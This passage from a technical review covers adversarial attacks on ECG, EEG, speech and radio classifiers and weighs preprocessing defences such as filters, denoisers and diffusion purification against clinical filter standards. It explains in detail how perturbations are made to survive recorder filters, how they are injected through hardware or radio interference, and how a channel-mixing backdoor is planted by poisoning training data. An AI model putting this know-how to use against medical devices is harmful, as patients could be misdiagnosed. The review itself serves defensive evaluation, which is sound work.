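| Coda and colleagues, speech | Low-pass filter, model retrained at each cutoff | Not reported | Ordinary attacks: success fell from 40% to under 20% at cutoffs of 500 Hz and below. Frequency-matched attack: 32% or more at every cutoff | No |
| Coda and colleagues, radio | Low-pass filter, model retrained at each cutoff | Not reported | FGSM and ordinary universal attack: success fell from 70% to under 40%. Frequency-matched attack: roughly constant, 82% on average | No |
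| Jia and Liao, ECG | None | F1 0.796 | F1 0.532 ± 0.059 | Not applicable |
| Jia and Liao, ECG | Median smoothing | F1 0.796 | F1 0.541 ± 0.055 | Not stated |
| Jia and Liao, ECG | Denoiser | F1 0.801 | F1 0.384 ± 0.024 | Not stated |
| Jia and Liao, ECG | Randomised smoothing | F1 0.802 | F1 0.632 ± 0.037 | Not stated |
| Jia and Liao, ECG | Training on SAP examples | F1 0.795 | F1 0.712 ± 0.013 | Not stated |
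| Jia and Liao, ECG | CPR, their own method | F1 0.793 | F1 0.632 ± 0.022 | Not stated |
| Kanthavel and Dhaya, EEG | Variational autoencoder | Not reported | Accuracy 78.6% | None reported |
| Kanthavel and Dhaya, EEG | Wavelet denoising | Not reported | Accuracy 74.3% | None reported |

### Low-pass filters on speech and radio signals

Coda and colleagues designed their universal perturbation for an attacker who plays it on a loop in the background, so it has to work no matter when the recording starts. They stored the perturbation as a list of Fourier coefficients. On each pass through training, they shifted it by a random time $t$ by multiplying coefficient $k$ by $e^{2\pi i k t/T}$, where $T$ is the length of the perturbation. This changes the phases but not the amplitudes. They then adjusted the coefficients to raise the classifier's loss. Without the random shifts, the speech attack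 succeeded 35% of the time when it lined up with the recording as in training, and less than 15% of the time otherwise.

The penalty that keeps the attack close to the data's spectrum has two versions. For a clean signal with Fourier coefficients $X_k$ and a perturbation with coefficients $V_k$, the first is

$$\sum_k \max\left(0,\; |X_k + V_k| - 2|X_k|\right)$$

The version for the last fifth of training measures the excess in decibels:

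$$\sum_k \max\left(0,\; 20\log_{10}\frac{|X_k+V_k|}{2|X_k|}\right)$$

A perturbation now incurs the same penalty for quadrupling the clean amplitude of a weak high-frequency component as for quadrupling that of a strong low-frequency one. This discourages the high-frequency noise that a low-pass filter would remove.

The filter test used a separate classifier for each cutoff, trained on clean signals filtered at that cutoff. The attacked signals were then filtered at the same cutoff and given to that classifier. The test compared the frequency-matched attack with FGSM, an ordinary universal perturbation and a version of the frequency-matched attack trained without either penalty. The attacks were scaled to have similar success rates at a cutoff of half the sampling rate, where a low-pass filter removes nothing.

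The version without the penalties makes the speech result more convincing. It came from the same training procedure and tolerated the same time shifts, but it lost more than half of its success at low cutoffs, as FGSM and the ordinary universal perturbation did. The frequency-matched attack lost at most about a fifth, if its success rate also started near 40%. The perturbation's spectrum probably explains that gap, because differences in how the researchers computed the attacks can't easily account for it.

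Matching the starting success rates, however, probably meant giving the frequency-matched attack more power, because FGSM beat it at equal size on the radio data, particularly when the noise was weak. That extra power, as well as the attack's frequencies, would help it survive a filter. Coda and colleagues don't give the SNRs used in this test. The radio attacks also may not have started with equal success rates, since the ordinary ones began at 70% and the frequency-matched one averaged 82%.

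The missing clean accuracy matters most at the low cutoffs. Much of the information that distinguishes consonants lies above 500 Hz, so a classifier given only lower frequencies may get many clean words wrong. The attack success rate excludes those words because it counts only predictions that were right before the attack. The test therefore can't show whether a speech recogniser would still be usable with a 500 Hz filter.

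Coda and colleagues also did not recompute any attack for the filtered classifiers; they generated all the noise using the original model and unfiltered signals. FGSM and the ordinary universal perturbation therefore took no account of the filter, and the drop below 20% is probably the best result the filter could achieve against them. The 32% for the frequency-matched attack is closer to a minimum, since an attacker with access to a filtered classifier could start from that perturbation and improve it.

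Making an attack resist filters can make it less effective against other models. Coda and colleagues also tested their attacks on Deep Speech, an off-the-shelf speech-to-text program, at an SNR of 5 dB. The frequency-matched attack changed 50.5% of the program's correct outputs, hardly more than the 48.3% for random noise. When they left out the decibel penalty, the success rate rose to 73.6%, so the penalty seems to have removed much of the attack's ability to transfer between models.

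Neither dataset is medical. The classifiers were image networks, pretrained on photographs, that took spectrograms of the signals as input. The speech was sampled at 16,000 Hz and the radio signals at 192,000 Hz, so the filter cutoffs have no direct equivalent for an ECG.

Shao and colleagues' ECG results give a rough estimate of how much an attack weakens when its noise is kept to low frequencies. Ordinary PGD cut their undefended network's accuracy to 39.1%, and SAP, whose smoothing halves the noise's power at about 12 Hz, cut it to 42.6%. Smoothing therefore reduced the drop in accuracy by 3.5 points out of nearly 50, while accuracy varied between the five networks with a standard deviation of about 7 points. On adversarially trained networks, with the noise computed on those networks, accuracy was 78.6% under PGD and 80.4% under SAP. These tests don't measure a filter's performance, because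 only the noise was smooth and the network still received unfiltered heartbeats. But they give little reason to expect a 40 Hz filter to stop an attacker who has prepared for it. Tiwari's finding that noise at 0–5 Hz did the most damage supports this, and *ECGadv* reports 99.64% success for an attack that accounts for filtering while computing the noise.

### Smoothing and denoising on ECGs

Jia and Liao compared defences on heart recordings, including two that change the signal before diagnosis. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network on eight of PTB-XL's ten parts, chose settings on another and tested on the last.

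Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of the samples around it. This removes an isolated spike, because one extreme value has little effect on the median. But on any stretch where the trace only rises or only falls, the median is the middle sample itself, so nothing changes. SAP noise consists of slow rises and falls, so a short median filter leaves most of it unchanged.

The scores fit this account. Median smoothing raised F1 under attack from 0.532 to 0.541, a gain of about a sixth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. Clean F1 stayed at 0.796, so the filter probably changed the clean recordings very little too. Jia and Liao don't give the window length. A longer window would remove more of the noise but would also flatten the QRS complex. They claim to beat "standard clinical preprocessing methods", but the only such method they tested was this median filter,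 not the band-pass and notch filters that recorders use.

The denoiser did worse than no defence. Under attack it scored 0.384 ± 0.024 (mean ± one standard deviation), well below the undefended model's 0.532 ± 0.059. Jia and Liao argue that a denoiser with no knowledge of the heartbeat preserves smooth adversarial features. That would explain a score close to the undefended model's, but not one so far below it. Perhaps they computed the adversarial noise through the denoiser, which gave the attacker a second network to exploit. Or the denoiser may have mistaken some of the attacked heartbeat for noise and removed that too.

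It is also unclear which denoiser Jia and Liao used. They call it CardioDefense and cite a 2021 paper, but a search did not find that paper. The only CardioDefense it found was Shao and colleagues' training method, which involves no denoising. The search did not find Jia and Liao's source for median smoothing either. Both results are therefore hard to check, and the denoising result is weak evidence about ECG denoisers in general.

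Randomised smoothing works quite differently, despite the name. The defender makes many copies of the recording, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. This smooths the model's decisions rather than the trace. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer then can't change for any perturbation whose total size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below

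$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts $p$ into a number of standard deviations. For $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about $2.3\sigma$.

This guarantee is weak for long recordings. A ten-second, 12-lead ECG with 500 samples per second has 60,000 values. If an attacker changes each one by 10 microvolts, the total size of the change is $10\sqrt{60{,}000}$, or about 2,450 microvolts. To guarantee that the diagnosis wouldn't change, even with $p = 0.99$, the defender would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 mV, which is as large as the height of a QRS complex and would almost hide the heartbeat from the model.

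Randomised smoothing's score of 0.632 was measured against one attack, and no proof supports it at this size of perturbation. Jia and Liao say that CPR matches its "certified robustness", but they compare F1 scores and report no guaranteed radius for either method. Randomised smoothing's improvement over no defence is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Its range starts at 0.595, just above the top of the undefended range and slightly below the top of the median smoothing range, 0.596. Jia and Liao don't state how many runs the ranges come from.

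They also don't state whether they computed the attacks through each defence. This may not matter much for median smoothing, which barely changes SAP noise, but it matters a good deal for randomised smoothing. An attacker who averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the signal, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, would probably do better than one who attacks the model without the defence.

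Training on SAP examples gave the highest score under attack, 0.712, and its range doesn't overlap with any of the others. Jia and Liao call this method an "oracle" because the model was trained on the same attack it was tested against. It still lost about a tenth of its clean score.

CPR resembles a filter that selects by time instead of frequency. One encoder handles the P, QRS and T waves, using a mask that marks where they are, and another handles everything between them. The diagnosis is meant to depend only on the first encoder. Jia and Liao prove that an idealised linear version ignores any noise outside the mask. An attacker can respond by putting all the noise where the waves are, just as they would keep it within the frequencies that a filter passes. Adding the mask alone to an ordinary network gave a score of 0.533 under SAP, the same as no defence, and lowered its clean score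 to 0.772. The gains appeared only with CPR's other training terms. One of these penalises changes in the first encoder's output when the recording is attacked, so CPR is partly a form of adversarial training.

### Wavelets and autoencoders

A wavelet is a short wave that dies away on both sides. Wavelet denoising describes a recording as a sum of wavelets of different lengths at different times, shrinks the weak ones and adds up what is left. A common rule replaces each coefficient $c$ with

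$$\hat{c} = \operatorname{sign}(c)\,\max(|c| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold set from the estimated noise level. Unlike a low-pass filter, this can keep a sharp QRS complex and remove equally fast noise between beats.

The rule completely removes noise in a coefficient that stays below $\lambda$, but noise in a coefficient already well above $\lambda$ changes the output by exactly as much as it changes the input. An attacker who knows the rule would therefore hide the noise under the strongest parts of the signal, such as the QRS complex in an ECG or a burst of alpha waves in an EEG.

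An autoencoder trained on clean recordings learns to rebuild its input, and it tends to turn any input into something that looks clean. A variational autoencoder compresses the recording into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026), which studied ECG denoising without any attacks, reports that an autoencoder disturbed the measured positions of the ECG's waves less than Butterworth filters did. This result is a good reason to test autoencoders as a defence, but a network that distorts clean ECGs only slightly may still let adversarial noise through.

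Kanthavel and Dhaya attacked three kinds of EEG model with FGSM and PGD. FGSM on the raw EEG cut accuracy from 85.2–90.1% to 62.7–68.4%. They don't specify which model, dataset or attack their denoising results are for. If the results are for FGSM on their convolutional network, wavelet denoising recovered about a third of the lost accuracy and the variational autoencoder just over half. Adding an attack detector to the autoencoder raised accuracy to 83.1%.

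These figures need caution, partly because Kanthavel and Dhaya's test is filter-unaware: the attacker computes the noise before the defender applies the denoiser. Some of their other numbers are also hard to reconcile. Without an attack, one model classifies 85.2% of recordings correctly, yet its rate of "incorrect system responses" is only 5.3%. They also report identical rates for incorrect responses under FGSM and for attack success before the defence.

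Another recent EEG study, Chowdhury and Hossain's *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026), reports higher accuracy under attack than on clean data, so the noise wasn't working as an attack. Their network's accuracy rose from 88.21% on clean data to 99.94–100% under FGSM at three noise levels, and a second network's rose from 47.66% to 99.44% under attack. The networks may have trained on FGSM examples and learned to infer the correct label from the noise, since the attacker uses that label to compute it. Chowdhury and Hossain band-pass filtered one dataset to 8–32 Hz, but they then turned the EEG into spectrogram images and appear to have added the noise to those, too late for the filter to remove it. They leave input preprocessing as a defence to future work.

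Benchmarks for EEG could make such results easier to compare. In *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the same tests to five training methods on three datasets and three classifiers. According to Jia and colleagues, Meng's group systematically evaluated the strengths and limits of various defences for brain-computer interfaces. A common set of attacks would also make denoisers easier to compare, if it included attacks computed through each denoiser.

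Image researchers have combined denoising with retraining. *Trans-defense* (2025) describes a denoiser that uses both the image and its wavelet coefficients, followed by a classifier retrained on denoised images. On three small-image datasets, it reports higher accuracy than either a denoising network or adversarial training. Because the classifier is retrained, this design is closer to Coda and colleagues' than to a denoiser placed in front of an unchanged model.

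### Diffusion purification

The newest denoisers first add noise of their own. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. To purify an attacked recording, the defender mixes it with random noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a_t}\; z$$

The number $a_t$ starts near 1 and falls as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier classifies the result. The added noise should disrupt the perturbation, and the reverse steps should then remove both, according to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which applied the method to images of tissue that might contain cancer. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that others have extended it to audio and three-dimensional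 scans.

Smooth perturbations are difficult for this method. Suppose a perturbation's power is spread evenly below 12 Hz in an ECG sampled at 500 Hz. White noise spreads its power evenly up to 250 Hz, so only about 5% of it falls below 12 Hz. To match the perturbation at those frequencies, the added noise needs about 21 times the perturbation's total power. For an attack at an SNR of 25 dB, that means adding noise at an SNR of about 12 dB, most of it at higher frequencies, where the ECG is weak. The diffusion model would then have to reconstruct the fine detail largely from what it had learned from other people's ECGs. It might do this well, but the detail could also be plausible without matching the patient's own ECG.

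Randomness makes the method hard to attack and hard to test. The same recording comes out slightly different each time, so an attacker has to find noise that works on most of the versions. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attempts on image classifiers. In the first, the researchers attacked 100 images, computing gradients through a simpler network in place of the diffusion model. The attack failed, and they suspected that the simpler network couldn't reproduce the variation in the diffusion model's output. The second attempt, on a weaker defence with only nine diffusion steps, succeeded. Attacking 64 correctly classified images took two data-centre processors two days, or about 1.5 processor-hours per image.

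The measured accuracy in that second test also fluctuated, because the purifier sometimes caused the classifier to mislabel an image it would otherwise have got right. A fair test also has to run clean inputs through the purifier repeatedly, or it will count these errors as successful attacks.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, computes a separate attack through each defence. It estimates the gradients with the two workarounds that Athalye and colleagues used, one of which averages over several random runs. Each run needs a complete purification, so the amount of computation grows with both the number of attack steps and the number of runs averaged. The researchers left one purifier, WavePurifier, out of these tests because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes, so the study does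 not measure its resistance to an attacker who plans for it.

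## Attacks that account for the recorder's filters

Attacking a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computation, but an attacker can easily plan for the filters in an ordinary heart or brain recorder. The speller templates and Jia and Liao's SCAR perturbation both stayed inside a chosen frequency band, but they were tested on stored data. On a live recorder, the attacker also has to deal with unknown timing, imperfect electronics and a heart that doesn't beat at a fixed rate.

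### Unknown timing on a live ECG

*ECGadv* considers a wearable device that classifies the ECG itself, so an attacker has no uploaded file to alter and would have to add the perturbation during the recording, through electromagnetic interference. The researchers only simulated this step by adding perturbations to stored recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, so their results include none of the noise or distortion of real equipment.

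The attacker in this scenario doesn't know which part of the heartbeat the perturbation will land on. The solution is to optimise the average result over many possible alignments. If $T_s$ slides the perturbation $\delta$ by $s$ samples and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen label, the attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\log p_t(x + T_s\delta)\right]$$

In the final version of the paper, the perturbation also has no power below 0.05 Hz, where a recorder removes baseline wander, or at 50 or 60 Hz, where it removes mains hum. This restricts the attacker very little. A 30-second recording at 300 samples per second has 4,500 frequencies, and only one, 0.033 Hz, lies between zero and 0.05 Hz. Even if the recorder had 2 Hz-wide notches at both 50 and 60 Hz, the attacker would lose less than 3% of the frequencies. Against a linear classifier with evenly spread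 weights, a filter-aware attack would keep about 99% of its effect.

The researchers made ten perturbations, each from a single recording, for each of the 12 pairs of true and target labels. They added these to 100 recordings from the same class, at 200 random alignments. In an earlier version of the paper, which had no frequency limits, the attack produced the target label 99.55% of the time on average and at least 98% of the time for every pair. In the version with the limits, the success rate was 99.64%.

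Those two numbers don't properly show how filtering affects success, because they come from different versions of the work, and the final version tests two filters without giving an unfiltered result. Both figures are also so close to 100% that a small loss from filtering would be hard to see. The researchers allowed large perturbations so that a single one would work on many people and at many alignments, which means the attack can lose some strength and still succeed. Because they restricted only the lowest frequencies and the mains hum, the result doesn't show whether the attack would survive a 40 Hz low-pass filter.

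The perturbation's length mattered more. Shortening it from 30 seconds towards 5 seconds greatly reduced the attack's success rate for most pairs of labels. The rate barely changed when the target was "other rhythm", a broad class that covers many abnormalities. It also fell more slowly for atrial fibrillation, possibly because one stretch of that rhythm is enough to label the whole recording.

### From simulation to hardware

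Ono et al. injected their perturbations into a live ECG. The system they attacked filters the signal to 0.5–50 Hz, cuts it into single heartbeats, rescales each beat to the range 0 to 1 and sorts it into one of five classes. It classified 93.4% of test beats correctly.

They kept each perturbation shorter than a heartbeat, because a long one is more likely to be spoiled by movement or a change in heart rate. To compute a perturbation $b$, they maximised

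$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[\log p_t(x + T_s b)\right] - \lambda \sum_{f\,\text{outside}\,0.5\text{–}50\,\text{Hz}} |B(f)|$$

where $x$ is a heartbeat of any class and $B(f)$ is the strength of the perturbation at frequency $f$. The first term is the averaging over alignments that *ECGadv* uses. The second penalises power that the filter would remove. It is a penalty rather than a ban, so a little power can remain outside the passband.

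One perturbation was designed to make beats look like premature beats from the upper chambers, and it succeeded 65.4% of the time in training. The other, which imitated premature beats from the ventricles, succeeded 56.2% of the time. Their peaks were 0.19 and 0.40 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 190 and 400 microvolts for a beat 1 mV tall, far above the 10-microvolt limit in Han and colleagues' attack. Ono et al. accept that a specialist who looked at the trace would probably be suspicious.

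In the hardware test, they recorded one volunteer with a healthy heart for two minutes at a time and injected a perturbation 40 times per recording through a wired connection. They did this ten times for each perturbation. The first perturbation produced an average of about five extra beats with the intended label per recording, and the second about three. These success rates, roughly 12% and 8%, are between a seventh and a fifth of the rates in training.

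The first result is harder to interpret because the classifier wrongly labelled about 12 beats per recording as premature upper-chamber beats even without an attack. If such counts vary like independent random events, an increase of five between ten-recording averages is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. The second result is clearer, since the classifier found no premature ventricular beats in the recordings without injections.

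### How much of the gap the filter explains

Ono et al. discuss several physical obstacles:

- The equipment adds its own noise and doesn't reproduce the computed waveform exactly.
- The system stretches each perturbation to fit the average interval between heartbeats over a five-second window, but individual intervals differ from the average.
- A perturbation that lands on a tall peak changes the maximum height of the beat. The classifier's input then changes everywhere, because the system rescales each beat by its height.
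- The step that finds heartbeats can mistake a perturbation for an extra beat, which forces the attacker to limit its size.

The study doesn't measure how much each obstacle contributes or compare the attack with and without the filter, so the filter's share of the gap is unknown. It is probably small, because the training penalty used the same 0.5–50 Hz band as the filter, which should have kept most of the perturbation's power inside that band. The perturbation was also added to the ECG after the sensor module's own filtering, so it only had to pass the later software filter.

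The lower cutoff probably did little damage either. The volunteer's heart beat about 75 times a minute, or 1.25 Hz. A pulse repeated on every beat has a constant offset, and the rest of its power lies at multiples of 1.25 Hz. The filter removes the offset, but the rescaling to 0–1 would have removed it anyway. The pulses came in short bursts and the intervals varied, which spreads the power a little, but most of it should still lie well above 0.5 Hz.

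Part of the gap may arise because the two tests used different beats. The training rates cover beats of all five classes from a public dataset, while the hardware test used normal beats from one person, which may have been harder to change. Adding the same perturbations to the volunteer's recordings in software, with and without the filter, would help check this. Any remaining difference from the hardware result would then come from the equipment and the timing.

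An attack with a low success rate can still be useful. Ono et al. point out that three or four premature beats in a row can suggest a serious problem, so someone committing billing fraud might need only a few. They think hospital staff are the most plausible attackers, because staff have access to the device and might know how the classifier works.

Xie's radio attack on the muscle-sensing armband had a similar gap. The preprint lists analogue filters missing from the simulation and small timing errors in the conversion to digital samples as causes, but doesn't separate their effects. Random noise sent in the same way lowered accuracy by more than half as much as the computed perturbation did, so much of the damage could have come from interference of any kind. The computed perturbation was much better at producing a chosen gesture, succeeding about 25% of the time compared with 1% for random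 noise.

### Interference inside the EEG band

Radio waves oscillate millions of times faster than brain waves, but a low-pass filter after the amplifier may not stop a radio attack, because amplifiers don't respond perfectly linearly. If a radio signal's strength rises and falls ten times a second, the amplifier can turn that variation into a 10 Hz voltage. That voltage is in the middle of the alpha band, so later filters can't separate it from brain waves by frequency. Shielding, or a filter before the amplifier, would have to block the radio signal first.

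Bagley and colleagues describe an attack demonstrated on three brain-computer interfaces: a speller, a drone controller and a meditation program. The electrode wires acted as aerials and picked up the attacker's signal, which could replace the user's EEG entirely if it was strong enough. The attacker needed no access to the software or the data.

In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) tested similar interference against models that detect epileptic seizures. They recorded the interference with an EEG cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp. They scaled it and added it in software to recordings from a public University of Bonn dataset, rather than injecting it while a patient was being recorded.

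The dataset has 500 segments of 23.6 seconds, 100 of which contain seizures. The researchers kept a quarter of the 500 for testing and filtered every segment to 0.53–40 Hz after adding the interference. Five of the six models were standard classifiers that used features such as band powers, and the sixth was a convolutional network that took the voltage trace as input. The table gives the models' accuracy with several kinds of interference.

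| Model | None | Theta noise (4–7 Hz) | Alpha noise | Beta noise | 10 Hz sine | 40 Hz sine | 50 Hz sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.2% | 67.2% | 94.4% | 20.0% | 47.2% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Support vector machine | 99.2% | 27.2% | 97.6% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Decision tree | 97.6% | 61.6% | 84.8% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Random forest | 99.2% | 20.0% | 77.6% | 92.0% | 83.2% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
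| Nearest neighbours | 96.8% | 27.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 79.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.2% | 20.0% | 21.6% | 86.4% | 36.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

An accuracy of 20% means the model classified every segment as a seizure, since seizures make up 20% of the test set. Most of the other errors were also false alarms. Hossen and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could design a signal that hides a real seizure.

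The researchers made the theta and beta noise by passing random noise through a band-pass filter. They computed no gradients and assumed no knowledge of the models, so this isn't adversarial noise in the strict sense. It also wasn't small, because they scaled it to a range comparable to the EEG. The random noise in the speller tests was far weaker and had almost no effect. In the theta and beta tests, the models may simply have classified the strong added activity as a seizure, which also involves excessive activity.

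Hossen and colleagues say that such signals are hard to filter out. They support this mainly by arguing that the models need the theta, alpha and beta bands, so a filter that removed noise there would also remove useful EEG. Their results are consistent with this, since theta noise did great damage even after passing through a normal 0.53–40 Hz filter. But they didn't test a filter designed to stop the attack, such as one that removed 4–7 Hz, or measure how it affected performance on clean recordings. They also acknowledge that a single frequency would be easier to remove, and their 10 Hz wave left an obvious peak in the spectrum.

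The closest thing to a test of filtering is the pair of sine waves at and above the 40 Hz cutoff. Neither affected the convolutional network. This may be because of the filter or because the network never relied on those frequencies, and it is impossible to tell which without an unfiltered test. The support vector machine still fell to 40.0% with the 50 Hz wave, which lies outside the passband. The filter's gradual edge may have let some of the wave through, or the amplifier's distortion may have created additional frequencies inside the passband, as the researchers saw when they injected a 10 Hz wave.

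The most harmful frequency also depended on the model. The convolutional network was most vulnerable to theta and alpha noise, consistent with the low-frequency weakness Tiwari found in EEG models. Logistic regression handled alpha noise well but failed completely with beta noise. These results don't support a precise ranking of the bands, because Hossen and colleagues didn't give every kind of interference the same power. Still, a cutoff chosen to protect one of these models could leave another exposed.

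### Preprocessing as the attack

All of these attacks are designed to get a perturbation past the preprocessing. Meng and colleagues instead assume the attacker controls a preprocessing step. Their adversarial filter is the matrix $W$ described earlier, which mixes the EEG channels but adds no new frequencies.

To find $W$, they minimised

$$-L(f(Wx), y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(Wx, x)$$

averaged over the training recordings. The first term pushes the model towards wrong answers. The second, the mean squared difference between the recording before and after mixing, keeps the change small. They searched for the largest $\alpha$ that still brought accuracy on separate validation data down to chance, which gives roughly the least visible mixture that does the job.

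The tests covered reactions to good and bad feedback, four kinds of imagined movement, and P300 responses. For each task, the researchers attacked three neural networks and one traditional method. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the four models when training and test data came from the same person.

| Task | Chance | Clean | Random mixture | Adversarial mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
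| Feedback | 50% | 69.8–74.0% | 67.7–73.0% | 48.8–51.1% |
| Imagined movement | 25% | 53.9–68.6% | 52.5–68.0% | 25.0–26.0% |
| P300 | 50% | 75.6–81.5% | 75.3–81.5% | 47.6–50.0% |

The random mixtures suggest that most of these models can tolerate a small disturbance in how the channels combine. They are an imperfect control because Meng and colleagues started the attack from the same kind of random matrix and didn't match the final mixtures for size, so some of the attack's extra damage could come from a larger change rather than a better-aimed one.

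A matrix $W$ computed on one neural network usually worked on the others. The weakest transfer left accuracy at 54.5% on the feedback task, compared with 65.0% on clean data. An outsider could therefore train a substitute model and compute $W$ on that, but would still need a way to insert it into the target system.

The recordings were filtered to 1–40 Hz or 4–40 Hz, depending on the task, before the attack. The attacked recordings also looked normal in maps of activity across the scalp. Checking the output for the right passband would not reveal the tampering.

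Meng and colleagues also used a mixture as a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. They applied a random $W$ to 5% of the training recordings and gave those recordings the label they wanted. The trained model behaved almost normally on untouched EEG, but when they applied $W$ to new people's recordings, the model gave the planted label at least about 90% of the time. Results within one person were less consistent, with success as low as 41%, probably because there were far fewer training recordings to poison. Poisoning only 1% of the training data still gave an average success rate of about 50%.

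A defender who tests only the finished model on clean recordings would probably miss this. They would also need to check the path from the electrodes to the model. Because $W$ is fixed, they could send a known test signal through one channel at a time and see whether it appears in others. Some legitimate steps, such as subtracting the average of all electrodes, also mix channels, so the defender would have to compare the result with the system's specification. An attacker who can switch $W$ on only during real use could still pass this test. Meng and colleagues leave defences to future work.

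A single-lead ECG is safe from this attack because with one channel, $W$ is a single number that only makes the trace taller or shorter. But someone who controls the preprocessing software can still change the filter's cutoffs or add a perturbation after the filter.

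## What filtering costs in diagnosis

A low-pass filter that weakens an attack also weakens any part of the heart or brain signal at the same frequencies. Doctors faced this trade-off with ordinary noise long before anyone attacked a classifier, so they already have minimum standards for filters and some measurements of what happens when a filter doesn't meet them.

### Recommended bandwidths

| Recording | High-pass cutoff | Low-pass cutoff |
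|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic ECG, adults and adolescents | 0.05 Hz or lower (up to 0.67 Hz if the filter causes no time shifts) | 150 Hz or higher |
| Diagnostic ECG, children | As for adults | 250 Hz or higher |
| ECG monitoring | May be higher than for diagnosis | 40 Hz or higher |
| Clinical EEG | 1 Hz or lower | 70 Hz or higher |

The diagnostic ECG limits come from Kligfield and colleagues' 2007 statement, and a search found no later revision. The 40 Hz minimum for monitors comes from an American standard cited in *The Effects of 40 Hz Low-pass Filtering on the Spatial QRS-T Angle* (Guldenring, Finlay and colleagues). *Digital DC-Reconstruction of AC-Coupled Electrophysiological Signals with a Single Inverting Filter* notes that monitors may also use a higher high-pass cutoff. The EEG limits come from *American Clinical Neurophysiology Society Guideline 1* (Sinha, Sullivan and colleagues,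 2016).

The upper frequency limit for ECGs has risen as recorders have improved. In 1975 the American Heart Association considered 100 Hz enough for a cardiologist reading a pen trace by eye. Digital recorders measure in microvolts, and keeping amplitude errors in adults to about 1% requires a 150 Hz cutoff and 500 samples per second.

Children's ECGs need a wider band than adults' because their QRS complexes contain faster waves, so a filter that suits adults could distort an infant's ECG. Rijnbeek, Kors and Witsenburg (2001), in *Minimum Bandwidth Requirements for Recording of Pediatric Electrocardiograms*, recorded 2,169 children at 1,200 samples per second and filtered their averaged heartbeats at cutoffs from 50 to 300 Hz. They looked for errors above 25 microvolts, which are visible on paper. With a 150 Hz cutoff, the tallest upward QRS wave in chest lead V4 had an error of that size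 in 38% of cases. With a 250 Hz cutoff, fewer than 5% of children under one had such an error in any lead.

A monitor mainly has to follow the heart's rhythm while the patient moves, so a steady trace matters more than exact wave heights. Kligfield and colleagues want diagnostic recorders to warn users who select 40 Hz and to return to the proper setting for the next recording. But *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography* (Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives et al., 2012) cites a finding that 75% of routine ECGs fell outside the recommended bandwidth. A classifier trained on hospital archives may therefore have learned partly from 40 Hz recordings, which a 40 Hz filter would change little.

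### Low-pass filters and the QRS complex

Kligfield and colleagues say that a 40 Hz cutoff invalidates any amplitude measurement used for diagnosis. Ricciardi (2015) reached a much milder conclusion in *Impact of high-pass filtering on ECG quality and clinical interpretation*. Despite the "high-pass" in its title, the study compared low-pass cutoffs of 40 and 150 Hz. Nurses printed preoperative ECGs from consecutive adult outpatients at both settings, and two blinded cardiologists read them all.

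QRS amplitude differed significantly between the 40 Hz and 150 Hz settings, and the cardiologists found more left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, at 150 Hz. The criterion for hypertrophy adds the heights of two chest-lead waves and usually sets the limit at 3.5 mV. The findings differed only for patients with sums between 3.3 and 3.7 mV, 1.9% of the study population. The cardiologists also rated the 40 Hz traces clearer and judged fewer unreadable, so Ricciardi recommends 40 Hz for this use.

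That seems reasonable for a preoperative clinic, particularly since wave height alone is a poor test for hypertrophy. The same filter looks harder to justify as a defence against attacks. If one in 10,000 recordings were attacked, filtering all 10,000 would change the hypertrophy finding in up to 190 patients and stop at most one attack.

Filtering barely changes measurements that average over a whole wave. Guldenring and colleagues studied the angle between the average electrical directions of the QRS complex and the T wave in 726 people, about two thirds of whom had hypertrophy or a past heart attack. Lowering the cutoff from 150 to 40 Hz shifted the angle by 0.13 degrees on average, with 95% of differences within a span of about one degree. By comparison, estimating the angle from a standard ECG has an error span of 40 to 55 degrees.

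Filtering distorts small, brief waves much more. A J wave is a notch or slur where the QRS complex meets the ST segment. In *Effect of ECG filter settings on J-waves*, Nakagawa, Tsunemitsu and colleagues (2014) found J waves in 112 of 665 consecutive patients with a filter cutoff of 150 Hz, then tried lower cutoffs on those 112. At 25 Hz, 42% of the notches turned into slurs and 28% disappeared, while 71% of the original slurs disappeared. J waves were also significantly smaller at 25 and 35 Hz than at 75 Hz and above.

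A simple model shows why notches turn into slurs. Suppose that a wave is bell-shaped, with width $W$ at half its height, and that the filter smooths the trace with another bell shape. If the filter halves the power at $f_c$, its own width is $w \approx 0.31/f_c$, and the wave comes out with

$$\text{width} = \sqrt{W^2 + w^2}, \qquad \text{share of height kept} = \frac{W}{\sqrt{W^2+w^2}}$$

Filtering at 25 Hz reduces a 10 ms wide bump to 62% of its height and widens it to 16 ms, which leaves it 39% as steep. A bump on the falling side of the QRS complex makes a notch only if it is steep enough to turn the trace upwards for a moment. A shallower bump only slows the fall, which a doctor sees as a slur.

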